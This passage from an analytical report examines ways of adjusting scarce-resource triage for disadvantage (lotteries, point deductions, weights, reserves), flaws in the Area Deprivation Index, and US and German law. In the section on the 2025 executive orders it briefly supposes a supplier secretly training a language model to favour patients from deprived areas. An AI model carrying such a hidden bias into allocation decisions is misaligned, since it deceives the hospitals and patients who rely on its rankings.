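Oregon chose a weighted lottery, and Pittsburgh chose to subtract a point from the score. A hospital could also use a tiebreaker, a reserve or a weight in the allocation formula. These forms can produce very different results for the same patients. In the example with 20 patients and 10 ventilators, the better-off area has six patients with an 80% chance of survival on a ventilator and four with a 50% chance. The worse-off area has four with an 80% chance and six with a 50% chance. Nobody survives without a ventilator. The table compares the forms and gives averages where the hospital draws lots.

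| Rule | Machines (better-off / worse-off) | Expected survivors, better-off area | Expected survivors, worse-off area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by chance, alone or with a tiebreaker, one point off or a weight of 1.5 | 6 / 4 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Reserve of five machines, filled first | 5 / 5 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Reserve of five machines, filled last | 3 / 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Plain lottery | 5 / 5 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
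| Lottery with two entries for each worse-off patient | 3.8 / 6.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Weight of 1.7 | 0 / 10 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The reserves and the weight of 1.7 only replace better-off patients who have an 80% chance of survival with worse-off patients who have a 50% chance. On average, each swap saves half a life more in the worse-off area and 0.3 fewer lives overall. The reserves and the weight differ in how many swaps they make.

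The lotteries do worse because they also pass over worse-off patients who have an 80% chance of survival. Giving patients from the worse-off area two entries each brings that area about 0.6 more survivors than ranking does, but 1.6 fewer people survive overall. A reserve could achieve the same gain with about 0.4 fewer survivors overall. A lottery is therefore an inefficient way to raise survival in a deprived area, and the argument for it has to be that it gives every patient a chance.

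### Tiebreakers and points

A tiebreaker favours disadvantaged patients only over others with the same priority. If tied patients have the same chance of survival, it doesn't reduce the expected number of survivors, so even supporters of neutral prediction have little reason to object. It has no effect in the example, because there are ten machines for the ten patients at 80%, but it can matter a lot in a more severe shortage. With only five machines, it would give the worse-off area four of them, compared with an average of two if the hospital drew lots. Four people would be expected to live either way.

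The number of lives lost to the adjustment depends on how wide the survival groups are. Under Oregon's groups, all 20 patients would tie. If the hospital then put disadvantaged patients first, the worse-off area would get all ten machines and only 6.2 people would be expected to live.

Points are easy to apply by hand, and a family can check the sum. But the effect of a one-point adjustment can depend on a difference of one percentage point in the forecast. Under the University of Pittsburgh guidelines, where lower scores get priority, a patient with an 80% chance of survival gets 1 point and a patient with a 50% chance gets 3. Taking a point off for a deprived neighbourhood brings the second patient down to 2, still behind the first. If that patient's chance were 51%, the score would be 2 before the deduction and 1 after it, and the two patients would tie.

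The one-point deduction also helps patients with poor chances proportionally more. When a patient from a deprived neighbourhood with a 51% chance of survival ties with a patient from elsewhere with an 80% chance, the deduction has the same effect as giving the first patient's chance a weight of about 1.6. A patient from a deprived neighbourhood with a 10% chance drops from 4 points to 3 and ties with a patient from elsewhere with a 50% chance, which is equivalent to a weight of 5. Few people who support the deduction would choose a rule that favours disadvantaged patients most when treatment is least likely to work.

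The University of Pittsburgh gives the range of scores as 1 to 8, but a deprived patient in the best risk band would score 0. A programmer turning these rules into software has to decide whether to allow 0 or stop at 1. Suppose the six worse-off patients with a 50% chance of survival had a 51% chance instead. If the program allows 0, the four worse-off patients at 80% go first, 12 others tie for the remaining six machines, and on average 7.1 people live. If it stops at 1, 16 patients tie for ten machines and on average 6.9 live.

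The other detail is an option to sort scores into colour groups, with 1–3 as red, 4–5 as orange and 6–8 as yellow. Leaving aside the deduction for essential workers, the one-point neighbourhood deduction then changes a patient's group only if the score was 4 or 6. A score of 4 means a risk of death above 75%. A score of 6 means a risk of 25–49% in someone whom doctors expect to die within a year anyway. Patients with better prospects stay in the same group, so the neighbourhood deduction would mostly help people whom a ventilator is unlikely to save. The university calls both ways of grouping reasonable, but the choice between them changes which disadvantaged patients benefit.

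### A weight in the formula

A disadvantage weight multiplies the predicted benefit of each disadvantaged patient. With a weight of 1.5, a disadvantaged patient with a predicted benefit of 0.5 scores 0.75 and still ranks behind a better-off patient at 0.8. With a weight of 1.7, the same patient scores 0.85 and ranks ahead. The order changes when the weight passes 1.6, which is 0.8 divided by 0.5.

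The result jumps at a weight of 1.6 because six worse-off patients have the same chance, so all six move up the ranking at once. No weight guarantees the worse-off area exactly five machines. At exactly 1.6, 12 patients tie for six machines and the hospital has to draw lots.

Real forecasts vary more, which makes the jump more gradual. Suppose the six patients had chances of 45%, 47%, 49%, 51%, 53% and 55%. A weight of 1.5 would move one machine to the worse-off area, 1.6 would move three and 1.7 would move four. Expected survivors would fall from 8.0 to about 7.8, 7.2 and 6.9. The jump returns if the advisor sorts patients into a few broad bands, so a hospital that wants a weight should apply it to the percentages rather than the bands.

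The cost of a given weight also depends on supply:

| Machines for the 20 patients | Expected survivors, no weight | Expected survivors, weight of 1.7 | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 0.3 |

With five machines, four go to worse-off patients at 80%, whom nobody would object to treating, and the weight changes only who gets the fifth. With 15 machines, nearly every patient at 80% gets one regardless of the weight. The weight causes the largest expected loss at supply levels in between, when the cut-off falls between the two kinds of patient. A hospital can't judge a weight from the number alone, so it should calculate the expected loss at several levels of supply before an emergency.

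### Reserves

A weight limits how bad each swap can be, but not how many swaps the hospital makes. With a weight of 1.7, the hospital never passes over a patient whose chance is more than 1.7 times that of the person chosen. A reserve of five of the ten machines for the worse-off area caps the number of swaps, so the number of survivors can't fall from 8.0 to 6.2. It doesn't limit how bad each swap can be, though. If the worse-off area's fifth-best patient had a 5% chance, the reserve would still give that patient a machine that could have gone to someone with an 80% chance. A hospital can combine the two limits by returning a reserved machine to the common pool when no eligible patient's chance is close enough to that of the person who would otherwise get it.

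Economists who study school admissions and similar systems brought reserves into the pandemic debate. Sönmez and Pathak, in *Categorized Priority Systems*, argued that a reserve might reduce disparities better than existing methods. Pathak, Persad and colleagues (2022), in *Reserve system design for allocation of scarce medical resources in a pandemic*, use New York's experience as an example. The state's Task Force had refused to give health workers priority for ventilators, partly because they might take every machine in some communities. A single ranking must give health workers priority for all the ventilators or for none, while a reserve could give them priority for some and leave the rest open to everyone. People who disagree about correcting for disadvantage could compromise in the same way, allocating one part of the supply by prognosis alone and negotiating the size of the part that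 corrects for disadvantage.

The order in which the hospital fills the reserve matters as much as its size. Pathak and colleagues imagine 100 intensive care beds, 20 of them reserved for essential workers. The patients are 80 essential workers and 120 others, and both groups have the same spread of prognoses.

| Rule | Beds for essential workers | Beds for others |
|---|---|---|
| No priority | 40 | 60 |
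| Reserve filled first | 40 | 60 |
| Reserve filled last | 52 | 48 |
| Essential workers always first | 80 | 20 |

If the hospital fills the reserved beds first, they go to the 20 essential workers with the best scores, who would have got beds anyway. The other patients then get more of the open beds, so the reserve has no effect. If the hospital fills the open beds first, essential workers take 32 of the 80 and then get all 20 reserved beds as well. Filling the open beds first therefore gives essential workers 12 more beds and other patients 12 fewer, but many readers of the policy would never notice the choice of order.

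In the ventilator example, ranking already gives the worse-off area four machines, so a reserve of four changes nothing if the hospital fills it first. A reserve of five adds one machine if filled first and three on average if filled last. Pathak and colleagues call filling the reserve first a "minimum guarantee" and filling it last "over and above". A minimum guarantee suits a hospital that wants to stop a group from falling below a set share, while over and above suits one that wants to give the group extra.

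More than a dozen American states and local jurisdictions reserved some of the first COVID-19 vaccines for particular groups. The National Academies' framework recommended reserving 10% for the most vulnerable quarter of areas in each state, and it also inspired the use of social vulnerability to break ties. Massachusetts set aside 20% for hard-hit communities, over and above what they received from the general supply. Under its ventilator guidance, however, providers could not consider socioeconomic status. Connecticut began with 10% over and above the general supply, then moved to a minimum guarantee of 25%, which counted doses from the general supply. California reserved 40% for its most vulnerable quarter of areas. Tennessee cut its reserve for vulnerable counties from 10% to 5% within two months.

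A reserve is easy to run for vaccines because they arrive in batches. Ventilators become available one at a time, so an advisor would need a running count of reserved and unreserved machines and a rule for which kind comes next. If each day's unreserved machines always come before the reserved ones, the hospital has chosen an over-and-above reserve without meaning to.

### A weighted lottery in practice

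Pittsburgh's hospital system ran a lottery weighted by disadvantage. In December 2021 it learned that it would receive 450 doses of an antibody drug that protects people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how an advisory group designed the lottery in two weeks. More than 200,000 patients might have qualified, so the group restricted the first draw to the 10,834 with the most severe immune problems.

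The 1,800 people from neighbourhoods scoring at least 80 out of 100 on the Area Deprivation Index got two entries in the lottery, and everyone else got one. The system gave people without a home a score of 100. Staff who could not see patients' names or characteristics drew the winners with a random number generator, while two of them watched the procedure.

With one entry each, everyone would have had a 4.2% chance of a dose. The second entry raised the chance to about 7.1% for people from deprived neighbourhoods and lowered it to about 3.6% for everyone else. In the actual draw, people from deprived neighbourhoods won 131 doses, or 29.1%, compared with 16.6% in simulated draws without the extra entry. A third entry would have raised their share to about 37% and cut other people's chance to 3.1%. McCreary and colleagues explain why people from deprived areas should get more entries than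 others, but not why they should get two rather than some other number.

One of their reasons was that people in these areas were more likely to catch the virus, so protecting them would also benefit the community. That reason, like Oregon's use of death rates, suits prevention better than a ventilator lottery. Patients who lost the first draw for the drug could also win a later one, whereas a patient who loses a draw for a ventilator may not live to enter another. The system eventually offered the drug to everyone in the top group.

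The scheme had more effect on who won than on who was treated. Only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Many declined it, and others didn't answer the phone or turned out to be ineligible. Residents of deprived neighbourhoods took it up at the same rate as other winners, about 28%, so they kept the advantage the scheme gave them. But only 3 of the 41 Black winners received it, compared with 118 of the 402 White winners. Staff reached fewer Black winners by phone, and fewer of those they reached agreed. The group is small, but the gap is too wide for chance alone to explain. Black patients made up 7.1% of the people eligible, 9.1% of the winners and 2.4% of those treated. When patients have to collect a resource, better odds help little if they lack transport, trust or a working phone number.

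A second lottery entry doesn't always double a person's chance. It almost exactly did in the drug lottery, but in the ventilator example, where half the patients get a machine, it raises worse-off patients' chance only from 50% to about 62%, while better-off patients' chance falls to 38%. Oregon's promise is about chances rather than entries, and it can become impossible to keep. With 16 machines for the 20 patients, better-off patients still have a 60% chance even if every worse-off patient gets a machine, so nobody can have three times anyone else's chance unless some machines go unused. Software that applies such a rule needs an instruction for that case.

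### Setting the size from public opinion

All these forms need a number. One way to find it is to measure how much total health the public would give up for a more equal distribution. Economists usually do this with a formula from Anthony Atkinson, who developed it for incomes. Health economists apply it to healthy years of life. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, set it out as part of a wider argument about triage. If a person has an amount *h*, society values it at:

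*h*^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε)

The parameter ε measures aversion to inequality. At 0, society cares only about the total. As ε rises, gains to people who have little count for more. (At exactly 1, a logarithm takes the formula's place.) A small gain to someone with *h* is worth *h*^(−ε), so the weight for a worse-off person relative to a better-off one is:

*w* = (*h* of the better-off person / *h* of the worse-off person)^ε

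Suppose people in the better-off area can expect 72 healthy years and people in the worse-off area 60. The ratio is 1.2, and the weight follows from ε:

| ε | Weight for the worse-off area | Effect in the 20-patient example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | None |
| 1 | 1.2 | None |
| 2 | 1.4 | None |
| 3 | 1.7 | All ten machines go to the worse-off area |
| 11 | 7.4 | All ten machines go to the worse-off area |

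The result changes when ε reaches about 2.6, and survey estimates can be far higher. Robson and colleagues (2017) surveyed 244 members of the English public and found a median of about 11. At England's levels of health inequality, that meant valuing a health gain for the poorest fifth of the population six to seven times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth.

A hospital that took this figure literally would put a worse-off patient with an 11% chance of survival ahead of a better-off patient with an 80% chance. Few of the respondents would probably endorse that. They were comparing health programmes for large groups, in which the better-off lose a little on average, whereas a triage team has to choose who dies. The formula's weight is also meant for small gains, while a ventilator can give someone decades of life. And the weight applies to a whole area's average, so a healthy, prosperous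 resident of the worse-off area would get all of it. A survey can support giving disadvantage some weight, but a hospital would have to ask people specifically about ventilators to decide how much weight to use in allocating them.

It would also have to decide whom to ask. Echenique and colleagues cite research by Costa-Font and Cowell (2025) showing that people's aversion to inequality falls as their income rises. A panel drawn mostly from a wealthy suburb would therefore tend to produce a lower weight.

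Since 2022, NICE, the body that decides which treatments the National Health Service in England should pay for, has been able to count a QALY as 1.2 or 1.7 when a condition is severe enough. Those weights depend on how much healthy life the illness takes away, so a rich and a poor patient with the same illness get the same weight. The 2022 methods have no fixed multiplier for health inequality between social groups, and committees use their judgement to take it into account. A hospital therefore can't take a disadvantage weight from NICE. The size of such a weight can matter a lot, since 1.2 would change nothing in the 20-patient example and 1.7 would give the worse-off area all ten machines.

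### Letting the weight depend on the shortage

Atkinson's formula depends only on ratios, so it gives the same weight to the worst-off whether everyone is doing well or badly. Echenique and colleagues think this is wrong for triage, because hospitals usually treat the sickest first but switch to saving the most lives in a crisis. They want a single measure of welfare that explains the switch, and they propose that concern for the worst-off should rise and fall with how well the whole population is doing.

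In their example, every patient is either strong or vulnerable, and a ventilator multiplies a patient's chance of survival by the same factor. With the numbers they use for illustration, it raises a strong patient's chance from 50% to 100% and a vulnerable patient's from 10% to 20%. Welfare, *v*, is a blend of the average chance of survival and the lowest chance anyone has:

*v* = (1 − *v*) × average + *v* × lowest

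When *v* is low, the formula mostly reflects the average, and the lowest chance counts for more as *v* rises. Because *v* appears on both sides of the formula, we solve for it and get *v* = average / (1 + average − lowest). The planner then compares two policies, one that treats strong patients first and one that treats vulnerable patients first. Echenique and colleagues prove that no other policy can beat the better of the two.

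Applied to 100 patients, their formula gives these results, with welfare in brackets:

| Ventilators | Vulnerable patients | Survivors if vulnerable patients go first | Survivors if strong patients go first | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 63.0 (0.441) | 69.0 (0.434) | Vulnerable first |
| 15 | 15 | 45.5 (0.363) | 51.5 (0.364) | Strong first |
| 50 | 30 | 51.0 (0.389) | 63.0 (0.412) | Strong first |

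Putting vulnerable patients first saves six fewer lives in each of the first two rows. Under the model, that loss is acceptable with 50 ventilators but not with 15. Doubling the number of vulnerable patients also changes which group should go first. For any supply, the strong should go first when the share of vulnerable patients is above a threshold, which rises with supply. With 50 ventilators, the threshold is just under 19%.

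A builder could give disadvantage more weight in a mild shortage and less in a severe one. This practical idea is attractive, but the model has limits that matter here.

It measures fairness by the lowest chance of survival any patient has. When there are too few ventilators for all the vulnerable patients, someone vulnerable goes without under either policy, so the lowest chance stays at 10% and the strong always go first. Treating 29 of 30 vulnerable patients then scores no higher on fairness than treating none. In the 20-patient example, anyone without a machine has no chance, so the lowest chance is always zero and the model would rank by survival alone.

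The model also defines vulnerability as a poor prognosis, whatever the cause, so a wealthy patient with an inherited disease counts as vulnerable but a poor patient with good lungs does not. To use the model for structural disadvantage, a hospital would have to replace the chance of survival with something like expected lifetime health. In the model, a ventilator multiplies every patient's chance of survival by the same factor, so stronger patients always gain more from it. In the earlier example of a monitored bed, by contrast, the poorer patient gained more, so giving that patient the bed would both help the worst-off and save the most lives.

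Echenique and colleagues also develop the opposite rule, in which concern for the worst-off grows as things get worse. They cite governments that protected poor pupils in hard times, such as the United States, which in 2021 barred states from cutting spending faster in high-poverty schools. For triage they prefer the first rule, and describe a New Orleans hospital that evacuated patients who could walk before the critically ill after Hurricane Katrina. The mathematics works equally well for both rules, so someone who thinks disadvantaged people most need protection in a crisis can accept every proof in the paper and still choose the opposite rule.

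The paper's warning about sudden switches is useful whichever direction a builder prefers. Suppose one ventilator is available for two patients, one strong and one vulnerable, and an advisor maximises total survival when welfare is below 0.4 and favours the worst-off when it is above. If the advisor maximises total survival, the strong patient gets the ventilator and the average chance of survival is 55%, which is above the threshold, so the advisor concludes that there is no crisis. If it favours the worst-off, the vulnerable patient gets the ventilator and the lowest chance is 20%, which is below the threshold, so it concludes that there is a crisis. Each rule creates the conditions for using the other, and software could switch between them with every update. A safer trigger is a quantity that the allocation doesn't change in the short run, such as the number of free machines per waiting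 patient.

### Deciding who counts as disadvantaged

Every form of adjustment needs a way to identify the patients it should help. Most American schemes use the Area Deprivation Index, which combines 17 measures. *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index* (Petterson, 2023) found that the index depends almost entirely on two of them, house prices and income.

The cause is that the index's makers at the University of Wisconsin added up 17 measures, some in dollars and others proportions between 0 and 1, without the usual step of first converting them to a common scale. Petterson shows the effect for values at the threshold that one Medicare programme uses. A median home value of $96,800, multiplied by its coefficient, contributes about 6,660 to the size of the score, while a poverty rate of 21% contributes 0.02. By the same arithmetic, doubling the poverty rate would change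 the score about as much as a 30-cent change in the median home value.

Petterson rebuilt the 2020 index from census data and matched the published rankings almost perfectly. Home values and income made up about 99% of the score, and the score's correlation with home values alone was −0.98. When he put the measures on a common scale, the correlation between the new rankings and the published ones was only 0.72.

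The error hurts poor people who live where homes are expensive. Nearly all of Washington, DC, falls in the three least deprived tenths of the country, although the city has many poor neighbourhoods. A patient from one of them would get no point under a rule that uses the national ranking. Places with few homeowners are another problem, because the index relies on the value of the few owner-occupied homes. In the tenth of neighbourhoods with the least home ownership, the average poverty rate was 21%, yet the median home value was about $350,000, above the national average. A 2023 revision adjusted for small samples but didn't put the measures on a common scale.

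Ranking neighbourhoods within each state removes some of the difference between expensive and cheap states, but an expensive city can still look better off than it is. Oregon's move from state to national rankings is therefore risky for poor patients in its costlier areas. The problem is simple to fix, because Petterson's standardised version uses the same data and tracks income more closely than it tracks house prices. A hospital can calculate it in advance and load it into the advisor.

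An index that ranks neighbourhoods by deprivation misses disadvantaged people who live outside the most deprived ones. In the Pittsburgh lottery, 44.6% of eligible Black patients lived in the most deprived neighbourhoods, compared with 14.5% of White patients, so the extra entry favoured Black patients. But more than half of them didn't get it, and about four in five of the people who did were White. This is a fault only if the aim is to correct for racism in particular, and it may be right if the aim is to correct for poverty. Lively (2022), in *Adding a Correction Factor to The Allocation of Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, supports the one-point deduction but argues that it doesn't go far enough, because discrimination also harms Black patients who live in better-off areas.

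Lively also describes places where the deduction would do nothing, such as Belle Glade, Florida, where nearly all the neighbourhoods served by the one public hospital are in the most deprived tenth of the state. If every patient gets the deduction, it gives none of them priority over the others. Weights, tiebreakers and extra lottery entries fail in the same way because they too compare patients within one hospital. Lively recommends moving patients to hospitals with free beds, as Arizona did with a statewide transfer system. An advisor that allocates machines across a region could instead reserve some for hospitals like Belle Glade's.

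Data about the patient could avoid some of these errors. Being on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, is a better guide to a person's means than the price of nearby houses. But insurance status was missing for 12% of the patients in the Pittsburgh lottery, while staff could look up almost everyone's neighbourhood from an address. The best approach is probably to use both. Pittsburgh did this on a small scale by giving homeless patients the highest score, regardless of how the index would have rated their address. The Medicare programme that Petterson discusses goes further by counting people who have both Medicare and Medicaid, people who receive a low-income drug subsidy and people in the most deprived areas. A hospital could copy that list, but a longer list covers more people, so the adjustment either takes more from other patients or does less for each person it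 covers.

### Counting the same disadvantage twice

Combining measures makes it easier to count the same disadvantage twice. If a patient gets one point for being on Medicaid and another for living in a poor neighbourhood, both points often reflect the same poverty. The simplest safeguard is to give a single adjustment to anyone who meets at least one criterion.

A subtler version arises when a hospital sets the adjustment partly to make up for a faulty score, as Pittsburgh did with its neighbourhood point. Suppose a score gives worse-off patients a 50% chance of survival when their real chance is 60%, and the hospital multiplies their score by 1.5, partly to compensate. They then count as 0.75 and rank below patients from the better-off area at 0.8. If the hospital later buys a model that correctly predicts 60% but keeps the weight, the same patients count as 0.9 and rank above them.

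The old weight of 1.5 combined a factor of 1.2, which made up for the bad forecast, with a factor of 1.25 for extra priority. Once the forecast is right, the weight should fall to 1.25, which brings the patients back to 0.75. A hospital that never recorded why it chose 1.5 could not work this out, so it should repair the predictions first, then set the weight, and review it whenever the model changes.

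## Checking what the law allows

Once a hospital has chosen an adjustment, it has to check whether the adjustment is legal. Lawyers usually ask which personal facts the rule uses, who applies it and why, rather than whether it repairs a prediction or adds priority for disadvantage. The law can therefore block a small repair that uses race and allow a larger adjustment that uses postcodes.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Pushes towards |
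|---|---|---|
| US limits on sorting people by race | In force, with no ruling on triage | Repairs and adjustments that don't use race |
| US disability and age discrimination law | In force | Neutral prediction of short-term survival, with repairs for disabled patients |
| US rule on patient care decision tools | Hospitals have had to comply since May 2025 | Repair |
| US order on disparate impact | Issued April 2025 | Neutral prediction, with less pressure to repair |
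| US order on AI bought by government | Issued July 2025 | Neutral prediction as the default |
| German duty to protect disabled patients | Binding, but no statute carries it out | Neutral prediction of short-term survival |
| EU AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or later | Repair |

No U.S. federal law specifies how hospitals should ration ventilators. Mikell and colleagues called for binding federal guidance, because without it each state can choose whether to address racially unequal triage. Hospitals must still follow general anti-discrimination laws, which rule out some designs but don't cover others.

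### Race and neighbourhood in the United States

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution binds governments, including state health departments and public hospitals. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination by organisations that take federal money, as nearly every hospital does. In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), the Supreme Court applied the same strict test under both laws and ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A rule that sorts people by race passes that test only if it is necessary for a compelling purpose, and few do.

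Rules that sort people by address face a much easier test. Courts generally ask only whether such a rule is reasonable, unless officials adopted it because of its effect on a racial group. The closest precedent is a Boston school admissions plan. For one year, the city awarded 80% of the places at its selective public schools by grades within each postcode, starting with the poorest postcodes. A group of parents sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the plan in 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2024, with two justices dissenting.

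Pittsburgh's neighbourhood point is therefore much safer than a point for race would be, but a hospital's reasons for using it matter. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned organisations that receive federal money not to use neutral-looking criteria, such as geography, as deliberate substitutes for race. The guidance is not law, but it shows where a challenge might come from. Because the Pittsburgh panel first considered correcting by race, an opponent could argue that the index was a stand-in for race. A hospital that wants to offset the effects of poverty should write that reason down. It could also point out that most people who got the extra entry in the Pittsburgh drug lottery were White.

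### New York's drug guidance

In late 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised three treatments for people at high risk of severe COVID-19, but doses were briefly scarce. New York State told doctors to sort patients into five groups by vaccination, age and risk factors, and generally to put patients with more risk factors first. America First Legal's *Jacobson v. Bassett Complaint* (2022) quotes the instruction that caused the dispute: "Non-white race or Hispanic/Latino ethnicity should be considered a risk factor". The state reasoned that longstanding inequities had raised these patients' risk. New York City emailed 75,000 addresses an advisory telling doctors to follow the state's guidance.

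Suppose Irene, who is white, and Joan, who is Black, were both 40, vaccinated and otherwise healthy when they caught the virus that winter. Joan had a risk factor under the guidance and Irene had none, so only Joan could qualify for the drugs.

Three white plaintiffs sued in two cases. One was William Jacobson, a law professor at Cornell. The Eastern District of New York's *Roberts v. Bassett* (2022) describes another as a vaccinated 61-year-old from Manhattan with no known risk factors. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Roberts v. Bassett; Jacobson v. Bassett* (2022) that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, because the guidance hadn't harmed them and wasn't about to. To be harmed, they would have had to catch COVID-19 during a shortage, develop symptoms, seek treatment in time, and see a doctor who followed the guidance and refused or delayed treatment because of their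 race. The judges emphasised that they had not considered the merits, and their order sets no precedent, so neither case settled whether the instruction was lawful.

The Supreme Court declined to review the cases in June 2023, a day after its ruling on university admissions. In *Roberts v. McDonald*, Alito (2023) agreed with declining review because the shortage was over. But in a statement that Justice Thomas joined, he wrote that governments may not ration services by race in response to general discrimination, or as a "convenient or rough proxy" for another trait. He thought New York's appeal to longstanding inequities would have failed. The statement is not a ruling, but in it Alito applied what the majority had written in the admissions case.

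Alito's objection applies to using race to improve predictions as well as to give extra priority. The New York State Attorney General (2022) defended the use of race because it is a known independent risk factor, which is a claim about prediction. If that was right, a doctor who ignored race would sometimes have given a dose to the patient who needed it less, so a believer in neutral prediction could have supported the guidance. It would still fail on Alito's reasoning, because he objects to using race as a rough stand-in for risk.

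The same objection would apply to separate SOFA cut-offs for Black patients and to Sederstrom and Wiggleton-Little's proposal, described by Mikell and colleagues, to give points back to Black patients in triage. Measuring kidney function more accurately avoids the problem because it doesn't use anyone's race. Backdating kidney waiting times is harder to classify, since only Black candidates qualified. Its defenders could say that it corrected a specific error for identifiable people. But the exception Alito quotes is for past discrimination that broke the law, and the old kidney equation was standard medical practice.

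Emergency rationing rules, such as ventilator plans, are hard to test in court because they take effect only in a disaster, and the shortage will probably be over before a judge hears the case. The lack of a ruling against a plan is therefore weak evidence that it is lawful. An advisor that allocates organs or care-programme places every day would be easier to sue over, because it would regularly turn away people who could show a loss. Legal threats can also change policy without a judgment. According to America First Legal, Minnesota, Utah and New Mexico changed their policies on race when the group challenged them, and New York did not.

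### Age and disability in state triage plans

The Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed several states' triage plans in 2020, after complaints from disability groups. It warned hospitals not to deny care based on stereotypes or on judgements about a disabled person's quality of life or worth. Alabama agreed not to use an old plan that listed people with severe intellectual disabilities as poor candidates for ventilators.

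Tennessee and Utah agreed to tell clinicians to adapt their scoring where a disability would distort it. The brain component of the SOFA organ-failure score depends partly on how well a patient speaks and moves. A man who has never been able to speak could therefore get points for a brain failure he doesn't have, and lose a ventilator because of them. Removing those points corrects an error in the score, and any AI advisor that reads SOFA scores from hospital records needs a way to do it.

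The office was more permissive about age. Hick and Hanfling write that it lets hospitals use age only if age clearly and independently predicts the outcome, which it did for COVID-19. Under that rule, a hospital could add age to SOFA, a change that reduced the score's overestimate of deaths among Black patients. Hick and Hanfling doubted that a general preference for younger patients would survive a civil rights challenge. White and Lo replied that the office had reviewed and permitted Pennsylvania's plan, which used age as a tiebreaker. But that approval wouldn't necessarily extend to a system that weighted age in every comparison.

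A 2024 HHS regulation also limits the choice of target. It was issued under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, the main disability law for organisations that take federal money, and it bars them from denying or limiting care using a measure that gives less value to extending a disabled person's life. An advisor that ranked patients by quality-adjusted life-years would place Frank lower because of his mobility problems, and would probably break the rule.

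None of these laws gives Frank extra priority because his district had few doctors. Federal civil rights law covers race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability, but not income. It therefore gives a poor patient without a disability little protection from a ranking that reflects poverty, and any help a hospital offers such patients is voluntary.

### The federal rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) added a section on "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper tools as well as software, including flowcharts used for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, so it would also cover a printed SOFA table.

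Under the rule, a hospital must not discriminate through its tools. It must also make reasonable efforts to find the tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one it finds. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* reports that HHS added the last two requirements after hospitals complained that they couldn't easily tell which tools were discriminatory. Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024) gives 1 May 2025 as the compliance date.

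The rule encourages repair, but its duty to search for risky tools misses SOFA because the score uses none of the listed traits. The general ban on discrimination still applies. If a hospital adds age to make the score more accurate for Black patients, the new version falls under the duty to search for and reduce risk. A builder should not drop age for that reason, and should keep the audit showing that adding age reduces errors, since that is good evidence of a reasonable effort. The rule doesn't define how accurate a tool must be for each group, and it neither requires nor forbids a neighbourhood point.

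The rule on tools still stands, but a federal court in Mississippi struck down other parts of the 2024 regulation in October 2025, and HHS announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026) and IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) both say these parts extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity.

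### The 2025 executive orders

A rule has a disparate impact when it treats everyone alike but harms one group more without a good enough reason. Ranking everyone by a score that overestimates Black patients' risk is a plausible example. In his April 2025 order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate-impact rules and told the Attorney General to begin repealing those made under Title VI. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations.

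Enforcement depends on the agencies because the Supreme Court decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people, including patients, can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. A hospital that keeps using an inaccurate score now faces less federal pressure to fix it, though the order doesn't forbid fixing it. HHS has its own Title VI regulations, separate from the Justice Department's, and a builder should check their current text.

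A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed in July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not promote. In December 2025, the White House budget office instructed agencies to update their buying rules by March 2026. The order applies to federal agencies that run hospitals, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, but it doesn't cover statistical survival models or private hospitals' own purchases.

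A supplier that secretly trained a language model to favour patients from deprived areas would clearly be at risk under this order. But the order makes an exception for judgements that the user asks for or can readily see, and a visible weight set by the hospital fits that exception much better than a hidden one. Still, an official could treat any disadvantage weight as ideological and a weight of 1 as neutral. The order doesn't address the objection that a weight of 1 is also a value judgement.

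### Germany: short-term survival only

German courts have gone further than American ones in saying what doctors may consider in triage. Nine people, most of them with severe disabilities, complained in 2020 that parliament had done nothing to protect them if intensive care ran out. Doctors were relying on medical associations' recommendations, which treated other illnesses and frailty as signs of poor prospects.

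In its *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021*, the German Federal Constitutional Court found that parliament had violated the constitutional ban on disadvantaging people because of disability. The court accepted the chance of surviving the acute illness as a criterion, because it doesn't involve judging what a life is worth. It rejected long-term survival, because disabled people with shorter life expectancies would regularly come last. It also warned that doctors might confuse disability with illness, and that a frailty scale could give people worse scores for needing help with daily life.

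The court defines disability broadly enough to include chronic illness that causes lasting and considerable impairment. Frank's mobility problems would probably qualify, and it wouldn't matter whether they came from poor medical care or a faulty gene. A ranking by life-years that put Eva far ahead of him would be hard to defend in Germany. The ruling protects disabled people but doesn't correct for poverty, since a wealthy patient with the same impairment would get the same protection.

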